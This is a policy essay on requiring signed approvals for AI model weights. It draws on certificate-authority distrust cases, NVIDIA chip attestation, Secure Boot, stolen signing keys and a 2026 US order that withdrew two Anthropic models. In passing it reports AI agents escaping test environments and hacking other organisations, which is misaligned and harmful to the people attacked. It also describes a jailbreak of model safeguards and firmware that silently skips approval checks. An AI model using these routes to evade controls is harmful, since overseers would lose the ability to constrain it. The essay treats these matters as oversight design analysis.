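### The false certificates for 1.1.1.1

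A log helps detect bad signatures only if someone checks it. Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA, Fina, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. All twelve were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice for more than eighteen months.

Cloudflare operates certificate logs and runs a monitoring service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates, but it missed the unauthorized certificates for its own address, 1.1.1.1. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (Cloudflare, 2025) lists three failures. The monitoring system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. It also filtered alerts poorly, and Cloudflare had too many names and certificates for staff to review by hand.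 Because staff would have received too many irrelevant alerts, Cloudflare had not switched on alerts for all its domains. Someone raised the problem on Hacker News on 1 September 2025, and Cloudflare's staff then misjudged two private reports before acting on a message to a public mailing list on 3 September.

Fina said that it had issued the certificates for internal testing and destroyed the private keys. It had already revoked nine of the twelve, some within minutes. Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare's warning, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused any of the twelve. An attack would also have required diverted traffic and victims whose software trusted Fina, which Microsoft did by default but Google, Apple and Mozilla did not.

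Finding the certificates took some luck. Most software that uses 1.1.1.1 does not check for log timestamps, so it would have accepted the certificates even if they had never appeared in a log.

### How browser makers discipline CAs

The makers of browsers and operating systems decide which certificate authorities (CAs) to trust through root programmes, such as Google's for Chrome and Mozilla's for Firefox. Chrome trusts a CA only if its value to users exceeds the risk of keeping it. CAs that fail this test mostly do so by handling their mistakes badly. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) describes a pattern of superficial explanations, repeated errors and broken commitments to improve.

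The main cases since 2017 differ a good deal in how much time they gave:

| CA | What went wrong | Days from announcement to cut-off for new certificates | Existing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec (2017–18) | At least 30,000 improperly issued certificates | 253 | Chrome rejected them in stages, the last in October 2018 |
| Entrust (2024) | Six years of rule-breaking and unmet promises | 137 | Spared until expiry |
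| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock (2025) | Repeated rule-breaking and lack of progress | 62 | Spared until expiry |
| Firmaprofesional (2026) | Missed a deadline for separating types of certificate | 82 | Spared until expiry |

Symantec had already issued about 2,600 certificates in 2015 that nobody had requested, including some for google.com. Google then required it to log every certificate it issued, according to *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates* (2018). In January 2017, someone posting on a Mozilla mailing list pointed out more suspicious certificates. Symantec's answers to Google raised the number involved from 127 to at least 30,000 and revealed that Symantec had let at least four outside parties issue certificates without proper supervision.

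Google led the response, proposing in March 2017 to shorten the accepted lifetime of Symantec certificates gradually from 33 months to nine. After months of public debate, it settled on a simpler timetable. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set 1 December 2017 as the cut-off for new certificates from Symantec's old systems. In April 2018 Chrome would reject certificates issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it would reject the rest, apart from a few issued by independently run CAs. The plan covered existing certificates because Google had lost confidence in the checks Symantec had made before issuing them. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, another CA.

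Entrust's certificates posed less of a danger. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) describes a pattern of failures but does not allege that attackers had obtained false certificates. Mozilla made its own decision a month after Google, having asked Entrust for a recovery plan. In *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, Wilson (2024) found that Entrust's new commitments were much the same as those it had made in 2020 and then broken. Entrust stayed in business by vetting customers for another CA, SSL.com, which checks control of the domain, signs the certificates and is responsible for any mistakes.

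Chrome can safely keep accepting old certificates because it dates them by their earliest log timestamp, which the CA can't forge without a log operator's help. It ignores the issue date that the CA writes on the certificate, which a dishonest CA could backdate. Firefox relied on the CA's date. Ayer (2024) argues in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that Firefox's cut-off had virtually no security value, because Firefox did not then require logging and a backdated certificate would probably go unnoticed. Ayer sees a cut-off date as a way to wind down a CA that has fallen short but is not immediately dangerous. Certificates could last at most 398 days, so all those issued by Mozilla's cut-off of 30 November 2024 would have expired by 2 January 2026, and Mozilla could then delete Entrust's keys without breaking any site.

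Many other programs copy Mozilla's list of trusted CAs into a format with no standard place for a cut-off date. Ayer checked the main distributors of these copies and found that most of the programs would continue to accept new Entrust certificates, while some would reject both old and new ones.

In 2025 Google gave Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock about two months' notice before Chrome would stop trusting their new certificates by default. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives only general reasons. The issuer names that Google told site owners to look for included the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) warned that certificate authorities that broke the rules during the phase-out could be removed sooner.

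Since 15 June 2026 Chrome has required CAs to keep website certificates in a separate hierarchy from certificates for other purposes, such as signing documents. Firmaprofesional (2026), a Spanish CA, had twice told Google that it intended to comply, but it did not finish in time. The case involved no known false certificates, but on 10 July Google set a cut-off of 30 September. Firmaprofesional accepted it and moved its website business to DigiCert. At the end of August, 948 of its old website certificates had not expired. A commenter on the public incident report objected that Firmaprofesional could still replace the offending CA certificates, and that leaving them in use until removal let the violation continue until it ended on its own.

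Google doesn't always remove a CA that breaks its rules. SECOM's *Missing Prior Notification and Approval for a Cross-Certificate*, an incident report from August 2026, describes how the Japanese CA, without Google's approval, extended Chrome's trust to two CAs run by another company. Google noticed sixteen months later, when the two CAs had about 53,600 valid certificates in total. SECOM found no faulty certificates, filed the missing notification and let the two CAs continue to issue.

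### A signer too large to drop at once

Google had good reason to doubt Symantec's existing certificates in March 2017, but Chrome accepted some of them until October 2018. In January 2015 Symantec had issued more than 30 per cent of all valid certificates, and by Mozilla's figures its certificates accounted for 42 per cent of Firefox's certificate checks. Google argued that removing Symantec immediately would expose users to so many errors that they would learn to ignore security warnings. It also noted that if only one browser rejects a CA, people tend to blame the browser.

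This makes each browser maker reluctant to move first. Gerv (2017), writing for Mozilla, said that choosing a date earlier than Google's would mean "leading on compatibility risk" and would need wider approval within Mozilla. Google's date would apply by default.

Even that date was too early for Mozilla. In July 2018, 3.5 per cent of the million most popular websites still used Symantec certificates that Firefox was due to reject, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*. By October the share was still well over one per cent, although DigiCert was offering free replacements. Mozilla put off the final step by one Firefox release, as it announced in *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* (2018). It acknowledged that the delay left users at greater risk, but thought breaking so many sites would be worse.

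### A public log of approvals

The same kind of log could hold approvals of model weights, with one signed approval per entry. Laurie and colleagues say their mechanism could log any kind of data, though they apply it only to website certificates.

A chip could check that an approval is in the log without a network connection. The data centre's operator would load the approval, its inclusion proof and the log's signed root, and the chip would need the log's key as an additional trust anchor. If the authority signs a thousand approvals a year, the log will have 10,000 entries after ten years, and a proof will need 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Adding an entry to the log takes far less time than evaluating a model, so the chip could require the proof itself rather than accept a promise that the entry will be added. An intruder who stole the approval key would then have to add the false approval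 to the public log before any chip accepted it.

The authority could still show a favoured data centre a second tree containing approvals that nobody else sees, unless something prevents such split views. A chip in an isolated building cannot compare its root with the roots others receive. It could store the last root it accepted and require a consistency proof for the next, but this does not help if the chip has only ever received the false tree. Mirrors offer better protection. Governments that distrust one another could each keep a copy of the log and co-sign its root after checking that it extends the previous one, and chips could require, say, two of three co-signatures. The authority would then need two of the governments to cooperate to get a hidden tree accepted. Requiring all three would be safer against hidden approvals, but any one government could then block new approvals by refusing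 to sign.

A rival state reading the log could see how many models the authority had approved, on what terms, and whether it treated domestic developers more generously than foreign ones. The state could also see whether a company's publicly offered model had been approved. It could not learn whether an evaluation was sound, or whether chips in a data centre it cannot visit enforce the check.

Somebody also has to recognise a false entry. On the web, a domain owner can do this because it knows which certificates it requested. A developer could likewise watch for approvals in its own name, but an intruder might invent a developer, and then only a check against the authority's own files would expose the fraud. At a thousand approvals a year, one employee could compare every new entry with the evaluation records, about four each working day. If every fine-tuned version needed its own approval,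 the authority could end up like Cloudflare, with more entries than its staff could review.

### Secret weights

A public log can cover secret models, such as military systems or unannounced products, because it need only contain hashes. Hashes protect the weights, since nobody can recover a terabyte of numbers from 32 bytes. The authority could publish a hash of the entire approval, with a random number added before hashing so that someone who already has the weights cannot confirm a guess about the conditions. Observers would still learn when each approval was issued and how many there were, which might be sensitive.

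Browser makers refused a similar request from companies that wanted to hide the names of internal websites in the logs. *Certificate Transparency*, from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, says that hidden entries would let attackers and untrustworthy CAs conceal dangerous certificates, and that none of the proposals balanced the companies' needs with the risk to users. The same objection applies to weights, because a corrupt approval looks exactly like an honest one in a log that contains only hashes.

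A hash-only log still has some value. The authority could compare the number of entries with its own records and discover that an intruder had used its key. It could not quietly backdate or delete an approval. It could also show the full text to inspectors from another country, who could confirm that its hash matched the entry made months before. But outsiders could not catch a dishonest authority unless they had a right to inspect the text, perhaps for a random sample of entries they chose.

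Chromium suggests another approach, a private CA that only the organisation's own devices trust. A defence ministry could likewise install its own approval key only in its own chips and leave its models out of the public log. Commercial chips would reject those approvals, so a leaked ministry key would not let anyone run forbidden weights elsewhere. Rival states would probably object, because they could not see what the ministry's chips were running. But the main log would remain fully readable, which seems better than weakening it for everyone to accommodate a few secret models.

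### Who could drop a signer of weights

On the web, whoever controls a browser's list of trusted keys can remove a CA. On an AI chip, that power would belong to the holder of the firmware key, usually the manufacturer.

A chip maker would be in a weaker position to remove a failing signer than Google was. Google could remove a CA that used the name of Taiwan's cabinet because Google does not need permission from Taiwan's government to distribute Chrome. A chip maker could hardly remove a signer that was also its regulator. Browser makers also have a commercial reason to be strict, since false certificates harm their users. A chip maker's customers would often prefer a lenient signer, and if the chip maker removed one, they might buy from a competitor whose chips still trusted it.

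Whoever held the power to remove a signer could use milder sanctions first. Google ordered Symantec to log every certificate in 2015 and proposed shortening certificate lifetimes in 2017, and both measures have equivalents for weights. Chips could refuse a suspect signer's approvals if they lasted more than three months or covered more than a certain number of chips. If removal became necessary, chips could still accept approvals logged before a cut-off date. If approvals lasted six months, the signer's last ones would expire within six months of that date. This gradual removal would suit a careless signer like Entrust, but not one whose key an intruder had used.

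The harder problem is removing a large signer. Symantec had about a third of the market, and removing it took nineteen months even though other CAs were ready to replace it. A single authority for weights would have the whole market. Having several signers would make it easier to drop one, but if each could approve any model, the system would again be only as secure as its weakest signer. Limiting each signer to certain developers or countries would contain the damage from a bad one, but each would then be the only signer available to the developers it covered.

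## Chip vendors as signers

Any scheme for approving weights needs the cooperation of the companies that design AI chips, so it might be simplest to let them sign the approvals too. They already put a secret key in each chip, sign its firmware and run services that confirm its state. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues for building on these features. Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA have many of the necessary features, and Apple already uses them to stop iPhone owners installing unauthorised apps.

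CNAS proposes a security module that stops a chip from working unless it has current firmware and, where the rules require one, a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The proposal is aimed mainly at export controls, so the licence covers a chip and not a model, but the same module could check both. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop the module. The hardest part is preventing tampering by owners with physical access to the chip, which vendors have not usually designed for.

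### What NVIDIA's data-centre chips already do

NVIDIA's H100 and its successors, the Blackwell chips, run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the hardware checks the signatures at start-up and then prevents changes until the next reset. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the start-up sequence on an H100 by intercepting messages between the chip and its driver, the host software that operates it. A small processor on the chip starts first, receives the main control firmware from the driver, and verifies NVIDIA's signature before letting that firmware run. Since this firmware normally comes with driver releases, NVIDIA could probably deliver an approval check in an ordinary driver update. Owners could avoid the check by keeping the old driver,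 unless the chip also rejected old firmware.

The chip can also prove which firmware it has started. It derives a key for signing reports from a secret fused in at the factory and measurements of its firmware. Five certificates link that key to the chip's permanent device key and, through two intermediate certificates, to a root that NVIDIA controls. A verifier, usually the customer's own software, checks this chain and queries an NVIDIA service to see whether any certificate has been revoked. It then requests a report from the chip and compares the measurements with reference values, which NVIDIA also signs and hosts. Customers can instead have NVIDIA's remote attestation service do all of these checks and return a signed result that other programs can rely on. NVIDIA collects the IP address and unique identity of each chip it checks this way.

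Nertney and Mandakolathur say that in confidential computing mode, which keeps a cloud operator from reading a customer's data, programs may run on the chip only after it passes this check. The measurements cover firmware and settings, not model weights. At present the customer decides whether to trust the chip, and can leave the mode off. An approval rule would need a similar gate, but the chip would have to accept or reject the customer's weights, and the customer could not opt out.

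NVIDIA says that the Vera Rubin NVL72, one of its newest systems, extends confidential computing from single chips to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. In a June talk, the NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) described the problem of attesting dozens of components as one system while preventing an attacker from substituting a component or relaying answers from another machine. An approval check would face the same problem, because a large model's weights would be spread across the rack.

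### Microsoft and Linux boot loaders

Microsoft has signed other organisations' software for more than a decade. When a PC starts, its firmware runs a boot loader, a small program that starts the operating system. UEFI Secure Boot, which became common with Windows 8 in 2012, makes the firmware refuse any boot loader not signed by a key on the PC's list of trusted keys. This keeps out malware that would otherwise load before the operating system and hide from it. PC makers fill in the list at the factory, and according to the Debian Wiki (2026), nearly every PC with an Intel or AMD processor includes Microsoft's certificates.

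Linux comes in many versions, called distributions, and Microsoft could hardly review every update to each one. Instead, it signs a short program called a shim, which contains the distribution's own key and uses it to check the later stages of startup, according to Lenovo. Microsoft therefore vouches for everything the distribution signs afterwards. Cox (2013) said in a Microsoft presentation, *Microsoft UEFI Certification Authority*, that such programs amounted to cross-signing and deserved deeper review.

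The arrangement let Linux start on most PCs without each distribution having to persuade every manufacturer to add its key. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, had its own key on only some PCs in 2013. Microsoft's certification rules for ordinary Windows 8 PCs also required manufacturers to let owners turn Secure Boot off or enrol their own keys. Debian's developers acknowledge that some people strongly dislike Microsoft's role as gatekeeper, but still advise users to leave Secure Boot on.

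Sullivan (2012), in *Free Software Foundation recommendations for free operating system distributions considering Secure Boot*, objected that people would have to trust Microsoft to start the official version of the Fedora distribution. The format allowed only one signature per program at the time, so anyone who removed Microsoft's key could no longer start that version with Secure Boot on. Developers who wanted a signature had to pay $99 (to Symantec, according to Cox), sign about half a dozen contracts, provide notarised identification and agree to receive targeted advertising. Bottomley, in *Adventures in Microsoft UEFI Signing*, described getting a boot loader signed for the Linux Foundation and called the agreements "pretty onerous", mainly because they seemed to reach beyond the software being signed.

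Some of Microsoft's conditions had little to do with whether a program was safe. In 2013 it would not sign anything under GPLv3, a free-software licence that protects users' ability to run modified versions on their own devices. Microsoft's *UEFI Signing Requirements* still lets the company refuse any submission at its discretion.

Microsoft also set harsher terms for Windows 8 devices with ARM processors, which included phones and tablets. It forbade manufacturers to let owners add keys or turn Secure Boot off. Williamson (2012), in *Microsoft confirms UEFI fears, locks down ARM devices*, attributed the difference partly to competition law. Microsoft had about 90 per cent of the market for PC operating systems and had reason to fear regulators there, but its share of the mobile market was tiny. In 2022 Microsoft tightened the terms on some PCs. Lenovo told buyers of its Secured-core PCs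 that Microsoft now required the certificate used for Linux to be off by default, so they would have to change a firmware setting before booting Linux.

Sullivan did not object to Secure Boot when owners controlled the keys, and noted that owners could even use it to keep Windows off their machines. An approval rule for weights could not let owners control the keys, because anyone who could enrol a key could approve any model. Such a rule would resemble the ARM rule, the part of the Secure Boot precedent that critics opposed most strongly.

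Microsoft has since delegated some of its review to outside parties. Pratishtha (2025), in *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates*, announced that from October 2025 organisations submitting boot software would need a yearly security audit by an independent, Microsoft-approved firm. For shims, Microsoft accepts the work of a separate review board, unless the board flags code that it cannot assess. A chip vendor could likewise sign only model weights that an outside evaluator had approved.

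### Customers, rivals and governments

Without an outside evaluator, a chip vendor would be judging its competitors, as Microsoft was. NVIDIA publishes its own models, so it would approve those as well as its rivals'. It also sells chips to many of the firms whose models it would assess. Microsoft, for example, develops models, and its Azure cloud service is adopting NVIDIA's new racks, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*. A vendor might be lenient with a large customer, or delay approval for a company that was designing its own chips. Unfair delay would be harder to prove than unfair refusal, and a developer could lose its lead in a few weeks.

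Vendors must also obey their home governments, which could order them to stop approving models from a rival state. A missing signature would not show whether the vendor had withheld it for safety or for trade policy. Buyers abroad are already suspicious. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported that a Chinese regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips.

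Each chip vendor would also have its own list of approvals. A developer with five versions of a model and customers on four makes of chip would need 20 approvals. On PCs, Microsoft's certificate became almost universal because manufacturers wanted to sell Windows machines, but AMD has no comparable reason to accept NVIDIA's approvals. Separate lists would limit the effect of a break-in at one vendor to that vendor's chips, which is an advantage over the web's system. But a developer whose model was refused could switch to a more lenient vendor's chips, and that vendor would gain the sale.

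### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

NVIDIA may not want to be a signer. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., rejected proposals for built-in controls that could disable chips remotely. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber argued that such controls create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and damage trust in American technology. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after the sale. He accepts software such as remote wipe on a phone because the user chooses and controls it.

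Reber's historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to access its keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it. The comparison only partly fits an approval rule. A stolen approval key would let someone run forbidden weights, but it would not expose private data as Clipper's stored keys could. An approval check could also work locally and in public view, unlike a secret backdoor, and CNAS argues that controls on chips need neither secret monitoring nor insecure access.

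The single-point-of-failure objection is stronger. One approval key would affect every chip that trusted it, and owners could not turn the check off. NVIDIA's firmware key already has similar reach, since its data-centre chips accept only firmware that the company has signed. But owners can normally keep firmware they are satisfied with, whereas an approval rule would require consent for each new model.

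### The signing keys stolen in 2022

In early 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and published part of what it had stolen, including two certificates for signing Windows software and their private keys. Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) reported that at least two malicious programs signed with a stolen certificate appeared within days in VirusTotal, a database of suspicious files. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* described a separate attack that used a driver closely resembling an earlier one signed with a stolen NVIDIA certificate.

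Both stolen Nvidia certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. Attackers could still use them because software often has to outlast the certificate used to sign it. If Windows rejected every driver whose certificate had expired, a printer might stop working a few years after its owner bought it. For newer certificates, Windows relies on a timestamp to show that the driver was signed before the certificate expired, as ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains. But Microsoft's policy exempted drivers signed with certificates issued before 29 July 2015, including the one that expired in 2014.

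Windows did not enforce certificate expiry or revocation when loading drivers, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse*. Newer copies of Windows 10 with Secure Boot on required a stricter kind of certificate, so the risk was mainly to older systems. Attackers also used certificates other than NVIDIA's. Cisco Talos' *Old certificate new signature* describes them using tools that altered the signing date on malicious drivers, together with more than a dozen expired certificates that someone had posted online with their keys and passwords.

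The stolen keys signed Windows software, so they could not have put new firmware on NVIDIA's chips. But an approval system could repeat Microsoft's mistake. Suppose a vendor replaces its approval key every year, and chips keep accepting approvals signed with the 2027 key until those approvals expire. Someone who steals that key in 2030 could sign an approval dated 2027 that expires in 2040. Chips could prevent this by rejecting any approval that expires after its signer's certificate, or by requiring proof from a public log that the approval existed before the certificate expired.

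### Leaving approvals to someone else

Vendors could avoid most of these objections by holding only the firmware key and enforcing approvals that others decide. The shim works similarly. Microsoft vouches once for a distribution's key, and the distribution then signs each release. A chip vendor could install a regulator's public key in its firmware as a trust anchor, and the regulator would sign each approval. The vendor would not see its rivals' applications and could not delay them. If every vendor installed the same key, developers would need only one approval per model version. NVIDIA might find this easier to accept than choosing which models may run, but the chip would still refuse its owner's instructions, which Reber opposed.

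The vendor could still undermine the arrangement by signing firmware that left out the check, and current remote attestation might not reveal this. Suppose a government pressed NVIDIA to make such firmware for a favoured customer, and NVIDIA added the firmware's measurements to the reference values. The chip would report its firmware accurately, every certificate would be valid, and the measurements would match the reference values. The regulator would learn only that the chip was running firmware NVIDIA endorsed.

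Using another company's verifier would not solve this. Intel offers one that can examine a GPU's evidence without sending it to NVIDIA's attestation service, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A regulator would need its own list of acceptable firmware. To make one, it would have to read the source code, build the firmware itself and confirm that the measurements of its build matched those the chips report.

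NVIDIA would have to open much more of its system before a regulator could check it, because most of the code is closed. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of the chip's processors handles attestation, because an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents conflicted. Ansari notes that the flexHEG designers recommend open-source security processors such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. With an open design, a regulator could check the code that measures the firmware, but it would still have to trust the vendor to manufacture the chip as published and to issue device certificates only to genuine chips.

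A single leaked copy could expose a vendor that secretly signed a second version of its firmware, because the signature would identify the vendor as the source. A regulator could also require vendors to enter all firmware in a public log, and could treat any chip that reported an unlogged version as non-compliant.

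## National regulators as signers

A government regulator that signed approvals could, unlike a chip vendor, demand a developer's documents and fine a company that lied in its application. A developer that was refused approval could usually ask a court whether the regulator had followed the law, whereas Microsoft may refuse to sign a boot loader at its own discretion. Governments already control what companies may sell at home and export, so signing would be a new way to carry out a familiar kind of decision.

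These advantages depend on how governments behave under pressure. The best evidence comes from June 2026, when the US government caused an AI company to withdraw two models worldwide within hours.

### What regulators can already do

The European Union has the most detailed powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. The office can first demand documents, then evaluate a model itself, and finally call for changes, according to Christoph's (2026) *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The evaluation can extend to source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the last power allows the Commission to "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider could hardly ignore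 the request, because fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Christoph puts the maximum fine for a company like Alphabet at more than €9 billion.

The European Commission says informal "technical compliance dialogues" are its first choice of tool. The Commission faced its first serious test after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from testing environments and hacked other organisations in the summer. By 6 December, it had only sent the two companies requests for information and was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

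Since 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public-facing services that could influence public opinion. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. The order explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

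A regulator exercises these powers by instructing a company to change what it sells or what its servers do, not by signature. If the company refuses, the regulator can punish it, but chips will go on running the weights.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic, an American AI developer, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both share the same underlying model. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work.

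On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives a timeline of the next day. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them said. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Anthropic received a formal letter at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable 5.

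Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to give any "foreign person" access to either model, wherever that person was. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter.

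An "is-informed" letter is an unpublished government letter telling one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes these letters as a fairly regular tool for restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds for extending the controls. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

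Applying these rules to Anthropic's models was new in several ways. Commerce had not previously treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Anthropic's customers had only remote access, and a bill to give Commerce power over such access was still before Congress. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the licence requirement covered every foreigner.

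Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that he gave no specifics. Officials separately told the company they were worried about a jailbreak, a method of bypassing a model's safeguards. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that China might have tried to copy the model.

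### What the two sides said

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. It argued that if this were the general standard for recalling a model, new releases would halt across the industry. Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe models, but only under a transparent process set out in law.

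Anthropic later reported that every model it had tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position. Anthropic had also told the government about the release beforehand, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company.

The government's supporters gave a different account. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the administration then acted reluctantly, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the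 decision on its own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic had an interest in playing the jailbreak down, but it named the models it had compared. The government's case reached the public mostly through leaked letters and officials' remarks, so it is hard to judge whether the government overreacted on 12 June. Kessler confirmed that no interagency review had taken place. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their agreement.

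Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that appropriate safeguards were in place. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to the German broadcaster DW. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, as the law firm Spencer Fane noted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

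The order ended before a court could rule on whether it was lawful. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike it down, as The Next Web reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Four members of Congress had already asked Commerce what evidence it had, what would persuade it to restore access and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

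A court may take months to rule, as happened in a different dispute. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early March, after the company refused its contract terms. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) discusses a 27 August ruling for Anthropic that left one designation standing. A developer that lost a six-month approval in March and won it back in late August would have had only a few days left to use it.

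### How allies reacted

The order treated Britain, Canada and France the same way as China. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney concluded that it is "never a good idea to have one option". French President Macron called the reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). A European Commission spokesperson said that security measures should not discriminate against partners. At their summit that week, the G7 governments discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models but disclosed few details.

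European researchers disagreed about the remedy. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wants Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could match Mythos and wants it to secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by trade threats.

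Even after the controls were lifted, Washington continued to decide with Anthropic which foreign organisations would get Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). If chips everywhere accepted approvals only from an American signer, allies would depend on Washington for every model they ran, including models they had developed themselves. France and Canada seem unlikely to agree to that after the events of June 2026.

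### Hosted models and weights on other people's chips

The order could take effect the same day because the weights stayed on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran. Customers only sent requests and received answers, so Anthropic could end access by refusing to answer. It cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and because, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, enforcing the rule selectively was impractical on a service that many customers share.

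Suppose a thousand companies around the world held copies of the weights and ran them on chips that check approvals. A letter to the developer would not affect those chips. The signer would have to deliver a withdrawal notice to each chip or wait for the approvals to expire. Operators who wanted to keep using the model would have little reason to let the notice through. If the signer had issued six-month approvals at a steady rate, those still in force would have three months left on average.

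A regulator that signs model weights could withdraw its approval without the developer's help. On 12 June, officials had to argue with Anthropic and then threaten it with penalties. A regulator that could send the withdrawal directly to the chips could skip both steps, but the developer would lose its best chance to point out a mistake before customers lost the model.

The chips could also enforce some distinctions that Anthropic could not. An approval could list the devices allowed to run the weights, so the organisations that Lutnick exempted on 26 June could have kept running Mythos 5 on their own machines. But the chips could not detect a user's nationality.

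If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use identical weight files, the files have identical hashes, and a chip that accepts one will accept the other. An operator with an approval for Fable 5 could leave out the classifiers and have something close to Mythos 5. To prevent this, the regulator would have to sign the weights and safeguards as one package, and the chip would have to run the weights only as part of that package. Anthropic's fix in June was a new classifier, and under this scheme every such fix would need a new approval, possibly in a hurry.

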